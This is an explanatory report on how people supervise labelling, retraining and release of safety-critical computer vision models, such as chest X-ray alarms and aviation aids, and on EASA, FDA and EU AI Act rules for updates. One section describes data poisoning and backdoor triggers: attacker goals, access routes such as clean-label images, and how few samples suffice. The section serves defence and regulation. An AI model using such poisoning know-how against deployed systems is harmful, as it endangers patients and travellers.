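# Human supervision of training data, labelling and retraining in safety-critical computer vision

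## How a vision model is labelled, trained, updated and recalibrated

Computer vision models are programs that find things in images, such as a tumour on a scan, a cyclist in a camera frame or a tank in drone footage. They learn to do this from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers supply many images, each with a label (the answer attached to the image, such as a class, a box around an object or an outline), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the outputs match the labels. Hospitals, roads and battlefields change, so developers later retrain the model, adjusting its parameters again with new or corrected data.

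Human supervision means that trained people check this upkeep and have the authority to correct data and refuse a model update. Positions differ on how much they have to check. One is that they should approve every update. Another is that updates should run automatically within limits that people approved in advance. A third is that machines should do nearly all the labelling, because experts have too little time to label so many images.

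Mistakes are dangerous wherever these models are used. In medicine, a model that has learned something false can repeat the error in every hospital that uses it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites November 2025 guidance for the US health sector that lists model poisoning and data corruption among the threats that need dedicated defences. Gupta and Passerone (2026) point out in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that a fully driverless car has no human to fall back on when its vision system overlooks a pedestrian. If a landing aid misreads a runway, the pilot has only seconds to notice. In war, an opponent wants the model to fail and often controls what its cameras see.

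A hypothetical hospital group uses a model that flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Air gets between the lung and the chest wall, which can be fatal if nobody spots it promptly. Every three months, the developers update the model from a pool of 100,000 new images. Radiologists label 5,000 of them. The other 95,000 either go unused or receive pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions, treated as correct during training.

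Collapsed lungs are rare, so a random sample of 5,000 chest X-rays may contain few of them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used two large public collections, NIH-CXR14 from the United States and PadChest from Spain. About 3% of the training images in NIH-CXR14 showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.4% in PadChest. At those rates, a random 5,000 images would contain about 150 cases if drawn from NIH-CXR14 and about 20 if drawn from PadChest.

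### Collecting and labelling the images

Images come from the hospital archives with their metadata (age, sex, scanner, viewing angle), and some do not belong in the set. When Pedersen and colleagues checked the two collections by hand, they found a skull X-ray labelled with lung disease, a greyed-out image, duplicates and wrongly entered ages. Software can catch much of this by comparing files and flagging images unlike the rest. A person can also know things that are not in the files, such as that one site sent only its intensive-care patients this quarter.

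Labelling is the step where software can most directly substitute for people. A radiologist can open the image, compare it with earlier scans and mark it as unclear. It is cheaper to have software extract labels from reports that radiologists have already written, which is how the 112,120 images in NIH-CXR14 got their disease labels. Pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions used as labels, are cheaper still.

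Collapsed lungs also show why somebody has to decide *what* to label. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, which may be far more conspicuous on the image than the collapse. A model can therefore score well by finding drains, which researchers call a shortcut. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of the positive cases had drains, and a 13.2% drop in sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model finds) on images without them. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier model whose AUROC (the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one) was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The weaker performance matters because patients without drains are the ones who have not been treated yet,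 and the alarm is meant to find them.

Someone who knows the ward will ask for drain labels, which a machine can generate but may get wrong. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) designed on its own. On held-out test images, the detector found every drain and was correct 97.1% of the time, and its predictions were then used as labels for several other collections. But according to Pedersen and colleagues, the drain annotations behind that test cover only patients with a collapsed lung, so the test reveals little about the detector's accuracy on other patients. They inspected a different detector's output on patients without the condition, and in three of the five images they examined, a drain was visible where the machine-made label said there was none. Five images are too few to estimate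 an error rate, but they show that a good test score on one group of patients is weak evidence that the labels for another group are accurate.

### From labels to a released model

Developers divide the labelled images into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the validation set to guide choices during development, and the test set only for the final evaluation. All of a patient's images must go into the same part, because otherwise the model can score well by recognising the patient. NIH-CXR14, for example, has nearly four images per patient on average. A script makes this split without error as long as the patient identifiers are correct.

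People have to decide what the test set should represent and who may alter it. Many developers would want at least part of it to be a trusted set, a small collection whose origin and labels someone has verified and which stays under separate control. A small test set makes the measured sensitivity less precise. If the hospital group reserves 1,000 of its 5,000 labelled images for testing and 3% of them show a collapsed lung, it has 30 positive cases, and one missed case changes the measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

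Training is automatic. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, a formula measures the gap between score and label, and the algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to shrink that gap. In its basic form, the procedure cannot tell a correct label from a wrong one. People can inspect the settings and progress curves but cannot usefully follow the parameter changes. Even the design choices no longer require people, as with the coding agent's drain detector, which trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card.

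The model raises an alarm only when its score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists rib edges, skin folds and tubes among the usual causes of false alarms. How many false alarms to accept for each collapsed lung found in time is a clinical judgement. Once that rule is set, software can find the threshold that best meets it.

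Calibration also matters. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 turn out to be positive. Pedersen and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.91 in their three tests but found every model miscalibrated to some degree, so a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate estimates of their risk.

A retrained model should pass a release check, which is a test or approval required before anyone uses it. Software can run the old and new versions on the same test set and block the new one if it does worse. A radiologist can look at *which* patients the new version misses and reject it even if the average has improved. A silent trial, which runs the model without affecting patients' care, gives both the software and the radiologist more evidence. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI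 for breast cancer screening*, ran a silent trial of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites.

### Why a fixed model gets worse

A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same image. Its performance drops because conditions stop matching its training data, a change engineers call drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates three kinds. The images may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Kelly and colleagues found that their system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. The frequency of the disease may change, for example when a trauma centre opens nearby. The right answer may also change, as when a new guideline includes small collapses that radiologists used to ignore.

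Drift is hard to detect directly because comparing the model's answers with true ones requires labels that arrive late or never. Automatic monitors track the images and the model's scores instead. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A monitor that combined images and scores detected the change, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly moved. Detection depended heavily on sample size. When one artificial test raised the share of male patients, 500 images were never enough to detect the change, and with 4,000 the monitor needed a 40% increase. The invented hospital group collects 4,000 images in under four days, but a small clinic might take months.

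An alarm of this sort is only a reason to investigate. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models in directions that could not affect their outputs. A monitor on those features raised the alarm all six times, though no answer had changed. Somebody has to label recent images to find out whether patients are worse off. This also applies to systems that report without a radiologist. Such systems lose the usual audits of disagreement between readers, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could review a random sample of the images reported as normal.

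### Recalibration, retraining and how often to learn

Once drift causes harm, developers have two main remedies: retraining the model, which changes its parameters, or recalibrating it without changing them. Recalibration adjusts the confidence scores to match observed frequencies, or the threshold to match the accepted risk.

Kelly and colleagues had to recalibrate the system during their London trial. They had set the threshold on data from 2016, and in 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They did not need to retrain the system, though at the second service it still flagged about twice as many women as the first human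 reader did.

Recalibration cannot make up for a model that ranks images poorly. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. Using a separate threshold for each machine instead of a common one reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised sensitivity. On the Philips machine, however, sensitivity was only 77% even with its own threshold, compared with 94% for double reading by radiologists. That comparison rests on 35 cancers, and the thresholds were set and tested on the same images, which if anything overstates the system's performance. A model that performs poorly on a certain kind of image needs better training data or should not be used on such images.

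Guan and colleagues report that recalibration was enough in most of the cases researchers have compared, and that full retraining was necessary only after major shifts. Those comparisons concern clinical prediction models, so they may not carry over to X-rays. Retraining on new data can also make a model worse at recognising rare conditions. In one study they review, repeated updates risked more false alarms even though the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history of data worked better than updating with recent data alone.

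Developers also choose when a model learns. In offline learning, they train it away from operations and then release a fixed version, as the hospital group does four times a year. Continuous learning updates the model automatically while it is in service, for example every night. Test-time adaptation, an extreme form of continuous learning, adjusts the model to the images it is analysing, without labels. Faster updates mean that a new scanner need not cause three months of bad alarms, but they leave less time for checking. That time falls from weeks in offline learning to hours with nightly updates and none in test-time adaptation, so people can then supervise only the rules for updating and the results.

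### Tampering with the data

Data poisoning, unlike the errors discussed so far, is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In evasion, an attacker instead alters the input to a trained model, for example by putting a patch on a road sign. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a reference vocabulary for both in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition, NIST (2025), classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal and access.

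The crudest goal is general damage, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The model gets worse on everything until it is unusable, and this usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. Targeted poisoning aims to cause one chosen error, such as a miss on a few particular images, and barely changes average performance. A backdoor is a planted fault that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, the X-ray model might work perfectly except on images with a certain small mark, which it would always classify as normal. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two attacks, because the attacker must influence the training and later also place the trigger in the images that the model reads.

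Access decides which of these is feasible, and for whom. The last column applies NIST's categories to the invented hospital group.

| What the attacker controls | What this allows | Who might have such access |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Wrong answers on genuine images (label flipping) | A labelling contractor; whoever runs the software that extracts labels from reports |
| Images and their labels | All three goals | An employee with rights to the archive; the host of an outside dataset |
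| Images that others label | Clean-label poisoning: every label looks right, and the harm is in the image | A partner hospital that contributes scans |
| Images that nobody labels | Chosen errors in models that also learn from unlabelled data | Anyone who can get images into the stream of 95,000 |
| Parameters or program code | Faults planted without touching the hospital's data | The supplier of a ready-made model or software library; a cloud provider that does the training |

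Clean-label attacks matter for human supervision because poisoned images can enter the training data even when a radiologist labels every image correctly. According to NIST, these attacks typically need more poisoned images than attacks that also control the labels, but they are more realistic because they assume a less capable attacker. Outside medicine, the greatest exposure is in the fourth row. Anyone can put objects beside the road where customers' cameras will record them for a car maker's training data, and an enemy can park vehicles in a field where they will appear in the drone footage an army uses for training.

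A poisoning attack can succeed with few samples. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 poisoned images to a dataset of a million through routine contributions. It also cites experiments in which 100 to 500 samples were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the dataset's size. If 250 such images entered one quarterly update of the X-ray model, a random sample of 5,000 drawn from it for human labelling would include about a dozen of them.

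Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to corrupt a model. NIST gives the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector that they are normal, so it later misses the real attack.

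## The case for having people approve every update

Supporters of this view treat a retrained model as a new safety part, which should not enter service until a responsible person has approved it. Aviation regulators come closest to this position in practice. Their reasoning starts from the problem that little of the method engineers use to check ordinary software works on a model that has learned from examples.

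### New data makes a new part

For conventional aircraft software, engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and test those lines. If someone changes a line, the engineers can work out which requirements it affects and test those again.

A neural network has nothing comparable to trace. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), its source code is in effect the training process and the resulting parameters, and the requirements document specifies neither. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a standard measure of thorough testing is also no longer useful. Engineers normally check how much of a program their tests have run, but a single input runs through practically the whole network, so one test can score 100%. The three work for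 Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to produce the safety evidence.

Training data therefore determines much of the behaviour that code determines in ordinary software. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. Suppose the hypothetical hospital group adds 3,000 X-rays from a new children's ward. Training adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for adults, so its answers on adults may change too, even though the adult images are the same. A reviewer might rule out such a side effect in ordinary software by reading the code, but testing is the only way to find out whether it has happened in a retrained model.

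A fixed neural network is normally as repeatable as any other program, so *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* is wrong to treat neural networks as breaking the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The link between what the engineers asked for and what the model does is statistical. Freezing a model at least keeps it repeatable from one flight to the next, which learning in service does not.

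### Test results belong to one version

Suppose a landing aid reads 30,000 independent test images without a mistake. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) then gives 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than about one in 10,000 such images. That figure applies only to the set of parameters tested. The next version will probably behave much like the last, but that expectation rests on a judgement about the retraining, not on the 30,000-image test.

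EASA applies this reasoning strictly in its guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the main requirements are that developers train the model away from the aircraft, deliver a static version under configuration control (a formal record of exactly what is installed), and document how they produced it, from the raw data to the final training run. Developers must analyse which safety evidence to redo even when they only move the same model to different hardware, so changing its parameters can surely require new evidence too.

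Software can run the release check on every new version without a person, but supporters of human approval argue that a test covers only what somebody thought to put in it. An ordinary test would miss a backdoor, for example, because the test images do not contain the trigger. A reviewer who knows that the new data came from an unfamiliar supplier has a reason to check for problems that the standard test doesn't cover. Whether reviewers find such problems often enough has to be measured separately.

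Regulators disagree about how much importance to give the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is uneasy about a draft industry standard, ED-324, because it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about the model as deployed, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and whether the data covers the full range of valid inputs. If such evidence were good enough, supervising every step of labelling and training would matter less, though each version of the model would still need its own evidence.

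### Someone has to answer for the change

Accountability is the most direct reason to have a person approve every update. The FAA's 2024 roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person and places accountability with the designers and developers. A named engineer who approves an update can be asked what evidence they saw, and can lose the authority to approve another. If an automatic rule lets a harmful update through, the people who wrote the rule may never have seen the data that caused the harm.

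Accident investigators also need to know which model an aircraft was running. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own cameras, they would be running 200 different models within weeks, and after a crash investigators would have to reconstruct one that existed only on the lost aircraft. With a fixed release, the whole fleet shares one model, one training record and one set of test results, and the operator can withdraw that version from every aircraft. Operators could save every intermediate version produced by continuous learning, but nobody would have examined most of them before they flew.

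Pilots and doctors also benefit from stability because they learn how a system behaves. A radiologist who knows that the X-ray model tends to flag skin folds as collapsed lungs will discount those alarms. If an update changes that behaviour, the radiologist's experience becomes misleading. An approval step gives somebody the chance to tell users what has changed.

A person can sign off an update without properly checking it, so approval adds safety only if the approver has the time and evidence to judge the update and can refuse it without being overruled to meet a delivery date. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it asks for a workable role with training and clear responsibility.

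### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They are still a proposal, and a second one is meant to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control.

In *Navigating the Runway*, the trade publisher Halldale reports that the agency told it certified settings do not allow continuous learning during operation "at this stage". Developers are to train offline and bring in updates through a controlled and documented change process. The relevant clause appears to be DS.AI.010, on scope. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone-regulation site 120magl, it excludes systems that learn online and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.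 A manufacturer cannot use the specifications to get an excluded system approved, although exclusion is not quite the same as a ban.

The controls on data are less specific about what people must do. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to make their data traceable, keep training, validation and test sets independent, control quality, and label data where necessary. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of EASA's earlier guidance, developers define how correct the labels must be and then verify that they meet that standard. Neither account mentions that a person must inspect every label. Aviation is therefore a better example of controlled updates than of labels checked by hand.

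Under EASA's September 2026 paper, an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people or other means fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Applied to pseudo-labels, this would mean that a developer could either check the labels or prove that the labelling model is good enough to trust.

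The ban on learning in service is part of a cautious approach that EASA set out in the second issue of its concept paper, non-binding guidance from March 2024. The approach builds on the agency's earlier idea of "learning assurance", which means planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA would at first accept no models trained on labelled data at grades A or B. It would accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at grade D, because methods for showing that they work on new inputs were even less mature.

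American practice is similar. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and its first approvals are for the fixed kind. One early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA the network's design and operating conditions, a description of the training data and how it was collected, and the test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Retraining the network on other data would make part of this evidence inaccurate. The committee behind ED-324 also decided not to consider online learning until after it had published its first standard, according to GlobalSpec's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). As of June 2026, the target date for that standard was December 2026.

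All of these bodies describe the restriction as a starting point. EASA refers to "this stage", the FAA to initial approvals, and the committee to a later document. Their reason is that nobody has yet shown how to prove that a machine can safely update itself in flight, and they have not ruled it out permanently. The case for requiring human approval of every update as a permanent principle therefore depends on the argument from accountability, since better testing methods could eventually answer the other arguments.

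In June 2026 EASA published a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and "Level 3" systems, which may operate with the human user at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). Learning in service is not among the additions the agency named, and reinforcement learning does not require it, because developers can train a system in a simulator and then freeze the result. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes another part of the draft, "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, which developers could also use for offline training. Neither account suggests that EASA has softened its position on updates.

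The draft may even strengthen the case for approval. A pilot who is watching can override the system if an update is bad, but at the highest level of automation nobody is watching, so the decision to release a version may be the last point at which a person can prevent the harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is more permissive. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and almost certainly the hospital group's X-ray model. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. It affects aircraft indirectly. An amendment to EU aviation law requires regulators to take the Act's requirements into account, so EASA is writing its own rules.

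Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to manage how they collect and prepare training, validation and test data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not require a human to make or check the labels. A provider could try to comply using pseudo-labels, but it would have to show how it controlled their errors.

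Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

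Article 14 covers oversight while the system is "in use", so although it sounds like the human supervision this position calls for, on a plain reading it applies to the radiologist who sees the model's alarms and not to the engineer who approves a training run. These two jobs are clearly separate in offline learning but overlap in continuous learning, where the system trains while it is in use. One could argue that the overseer of a continuously learning system must be able to spot a harmful update and halt the system. But Article 14 does not mention the power to refuse an update beforehand, which is stronger than the power to stop a system after it has changed for the worse.

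Article 15 comes closest to addressing the dangers of retraining. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with ready-made components used in training. Developers of systems that "continue to learn" after release must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs shape its own later inputs. This rule implies that the Act does not ban continuous learning.

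European law makes providers responsible for their data and for the effects of learning in service, but it does not require a person to sign off each update. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally triggers a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device before they happen.

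These duties do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring and law enforcement. The later date is for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, a group that included medical devices when the Act was adopted.

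### The cost of a frozen model

The main objection is that a fixed model becomes outdated while its update awaits approval. If a hospital buys a new scanner in January and the model isn't corrected for it until April, the approval process causes harm in the meantime, and incident reports are unlikely to record it as the cause.

EASA's answer is to monitor the model in service. Operators would define measurable indicators, watch for deviations and use what they learn in the next offline update. They would also declare in advance the conditions the model is meant for, so that a new scanner would be a reason to stop and check. The London mammography trial by Kelly and colleagues offers some support for this, because the team noticed the excess alarms and reduced them within weeks by raising the threshold. But monitoring only shortens the delay and cannot repair a model that no longer recognises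 what is in its images. A strict rule that people approve every change would also apply to the new threshold.

A developer can estimate whether requiring approval for every update prevents more mistakes than it causes. The number it causes is the number of extra mistakes the old model makes each day, multiplied by the days of delay. The number it prevents is the number a bad update would have caused before anyone noticed, multiplied by the chance that an update is bad and the share of bad updates that reviewers catch.

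Suppose, using invented figures for the hospital group, that the stale model misses one extra collapsed lung every ten days and approval takes 14 days. Each wait then leads to an average of 1.4 extra missed cases. Suppose also that a bad update would miss one extra case a day and go unnoticed for 60 days, for a total of 60. If reviewers catch half of all bad updates, approval prevents more missed cases than it causes as long as more than about one update in 21 is bad. If conditions change so fast that the stale model misses one extra case every day, each wait leads to 14 extra missed cases, and nearly half of all updates would have to be bad to justify waiting for approval.

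The case for having people approve every update is strongest where conditions change slowly and a single bad version can do great damage before anyone notices, as in a landing aid installed across a fleet. The case weakens as conditions change faster. It also depends heavily on the share of bad updates that reviewers catch, because a review that catches none delays every update without preventing any harm.

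## The case for automatic updates within limits approved in advance

Much of that delay disappears if people approve a set of rules once instead of approving every update. They decide beforehand what may change, which tests a new version must pass and what should halt the process. Software can then retrain and release the model by itself, as long as it stays within those rules.

Medicine has the most developed version of this idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the device together with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

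### Locked and adaptive models

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US device rules assume that a product will stay largely the same after it is assessed. Early medical AI fitted these rules because manufacturers sold "locked" models, which cannot change in use. But a manufacturer that wanted to improve a locked model significantly had to apply again, and Carvalho (2025) reports that approval sometimes takes more than a year. If the hypothetical hospital group described earlier missed one extra collapsed lung every ten days, a year's wait would mean about 36 extra missed cases.

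The FDA proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper as a middle course between locked models and models that change freely. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA has since refused a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, and pointed manufacturers to the plans instead. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that a company with one cleared device may not be proficient in the processes used to develop it.

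### What goes into a plan

The FDA set out what it expects in non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure (FDA, 2025). According to a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), the new edition still covers automatic updates, their frequency, monitoring and rollback, so the policy on these points does not appear to have changed.

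A plan starts with a description of modifications, which is a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release it. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, since two changes that are harmless separately may interact badly.

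The description must also state whether updates will be manual or automatic. An update is manual if it involves steps that need "human input, action, review, and/or decision-making". It is automatic if software puts it into service without such steps, a process the FDA also calls continuous learning. The hospital group's quarterly update would count as manual even if scripts did nearly all the work, as long as someone decided whether to release the result. That person would work for the manufacturer, because no FDA official examines a new version that follows the plan.

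The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, whereas EASA's proposed rules exclude learning in service. The FDA regards automatic updates as more complex, suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them and advises discussing them with the agency first. Its quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes. Approving the update rules once might satisfy that duty, but this is unclear from the guidance.

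Much of the detail is in an appendix of questions for manufacturers. The last column shows how the hospital group might answer some of them.

| Topic | What the FDA asks | Invented answer for the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where will new images come from, do they represent the patients, and what prevents tampering? | Adult X-rays from the group's own hospitals and listed scanners, with a record of each image's origin |
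| Reference labels | Who decides the right answer, how do they resolve disagreements, and is any of this automated? | Two radiologists label each test image, and a third settles disagreements |
| Retraining | What triggers it, and which parts of the model may change? | 30,000 new images or a drift alarm; the parameters may change but the model's design may not |
| Acceptance criteria | What must the new version achieve? | Sensitivity within five percentage points of the original model's, with no more false alarms |
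| Frequency | How often will updates happen? | At most once a month |
| Rollback | Is there a plan for returning to an earlier version? | Restore the previous version if an audit finds sensitivity below the limit |

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the latest one. If each monthly version only had to come within five percentage points of the previous version's sensitivity, four updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 70% without failing an acceptance test. Applying the same margin to the original device would stop the decline at 85%.

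The FDA also expects manufacturers to commit to dropping a change that fails its criteria. They may test again only if they trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, since a corrupted test file shouldn't block a good update, but deciding when it applies would be hard to leave to software.

Rollback gets less attention. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for it "if applicable", but does not set a deadline or say who should decide. Those details would matter more for a model that updates itself every night than for one that changes once a year.

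### Which changes a plan allows

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is close to the hospital group's model. A program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and flags suspicious images so that radiologists can read them sooner. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new data to raise sensitivity to a stated figure, and add support for more X-ray machines. The manufacturer retrains the model, reaches the target and shows that performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. After updating the product's labelling, the manufacturer can release the new version without another submission.

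The manufacturer then uses the same images to train a function that detects collapsed lungs. It is as accurate as the feeding tube detector, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. Equal accuracy does not make the two functions equally safe, because missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube. The FDA has not assessed the consequences of missing a collapsed lung.

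Changing the source of the labels can also take an update outside its plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which its plan allows. But the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. If the hospital group's plan specified radiologists' labels, a switch to pseudo-labels would probably require a new submission too.

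A manufacturer could propose automated labels from the start, since the FDA asks about them but does not rule them out. The FDA also asks whether mistakes in the reference labels are independent of the model's mistakes. A lack of independence is a serious problem for pseudo-labels in a test set, because if a similar model produced them, both models may miss the same faint collapses, and the test would count those misses as correct.

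*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan. IMVARIA's Fibresolve software analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly identifies) was 41.0% for version 1 and 44.6% for version 2. Specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) was 86.6% for version 1 and 88.0% for version 2. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

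The plan required the developers to show only that version 2 was less than ten percentage points worse, and they did so comfortably. That margin is generous when the starting sensitivity is 41%. A true fall to 32% would be acceptable, although the software would then find over a fifth fewer of the patients with the disease.

The company had also validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Repeated use of a test set can bias the results, because developers gradually learn which changes score well on it, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. Using the set twice is a modest risk, but an automatic system that updated every month would use it 12 times a year.

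### How many imaging devices have plans

Change control plans are optional, and few manufacturers use them. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. They think "unidentified barriers" must be holding manufacturers back, according to Eglovitch's report on the research, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

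Most of the plans are for imaging devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, about 4% of the 870 radiology devices on the FDA's AI list. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. One class of radiology measurement software refers to the plan in its name, according to an FDA order in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices* (2026).

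According to Allyn, FDA staff gave higher totals at a radiology conference in late 2025, saying that they had received more than 350 plans and authorised more than 110 devices with one. Those figures probably include devices without AI. The records are also unreliable. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database disagreed with its own summary of the device.

Fully automatic updating does not appear to have reached the market. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as "generally locked", with controlled validation even for changes that a regulator has authorised in advance. No exception to this locking is publicly known.

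American experience therefore shows that a regulator can approve changes in advance and leave their release to the manufacturer's staff. Advocates of automatic updates need to make a broader claim, but this experience provides almost no evidence about what happens when nobody at the manufacturer looks at the new version either.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses an EU proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices, objects that when manufacturers of innovative AI apply, they often cannot anticipate the changes they will need. The hospital group can easily foresee a new scanner, but nobody writing a plan for a chest X-ray model in 2018 would have included COVID-19.

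A plan can still help with an unforeseen problem if it lists the remedy. For example, if a new disease sets off a drift alarm, the plan might allow retraining on recent images whatever the cause of the drift. It would not allow the manufacturer to add the disease to the conditions that the model reports. Supporters can reply that this restriction is appropriate because unfamiliar changes most need human attention, but it means that automatic updates may be unavailable when conditions are changing fastest.

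Broader limits would cover more surprises but make it harder for a regulator to judge safety in advance, so the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes. European law is less settled. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the AI Act exempts changes defined in advance but does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

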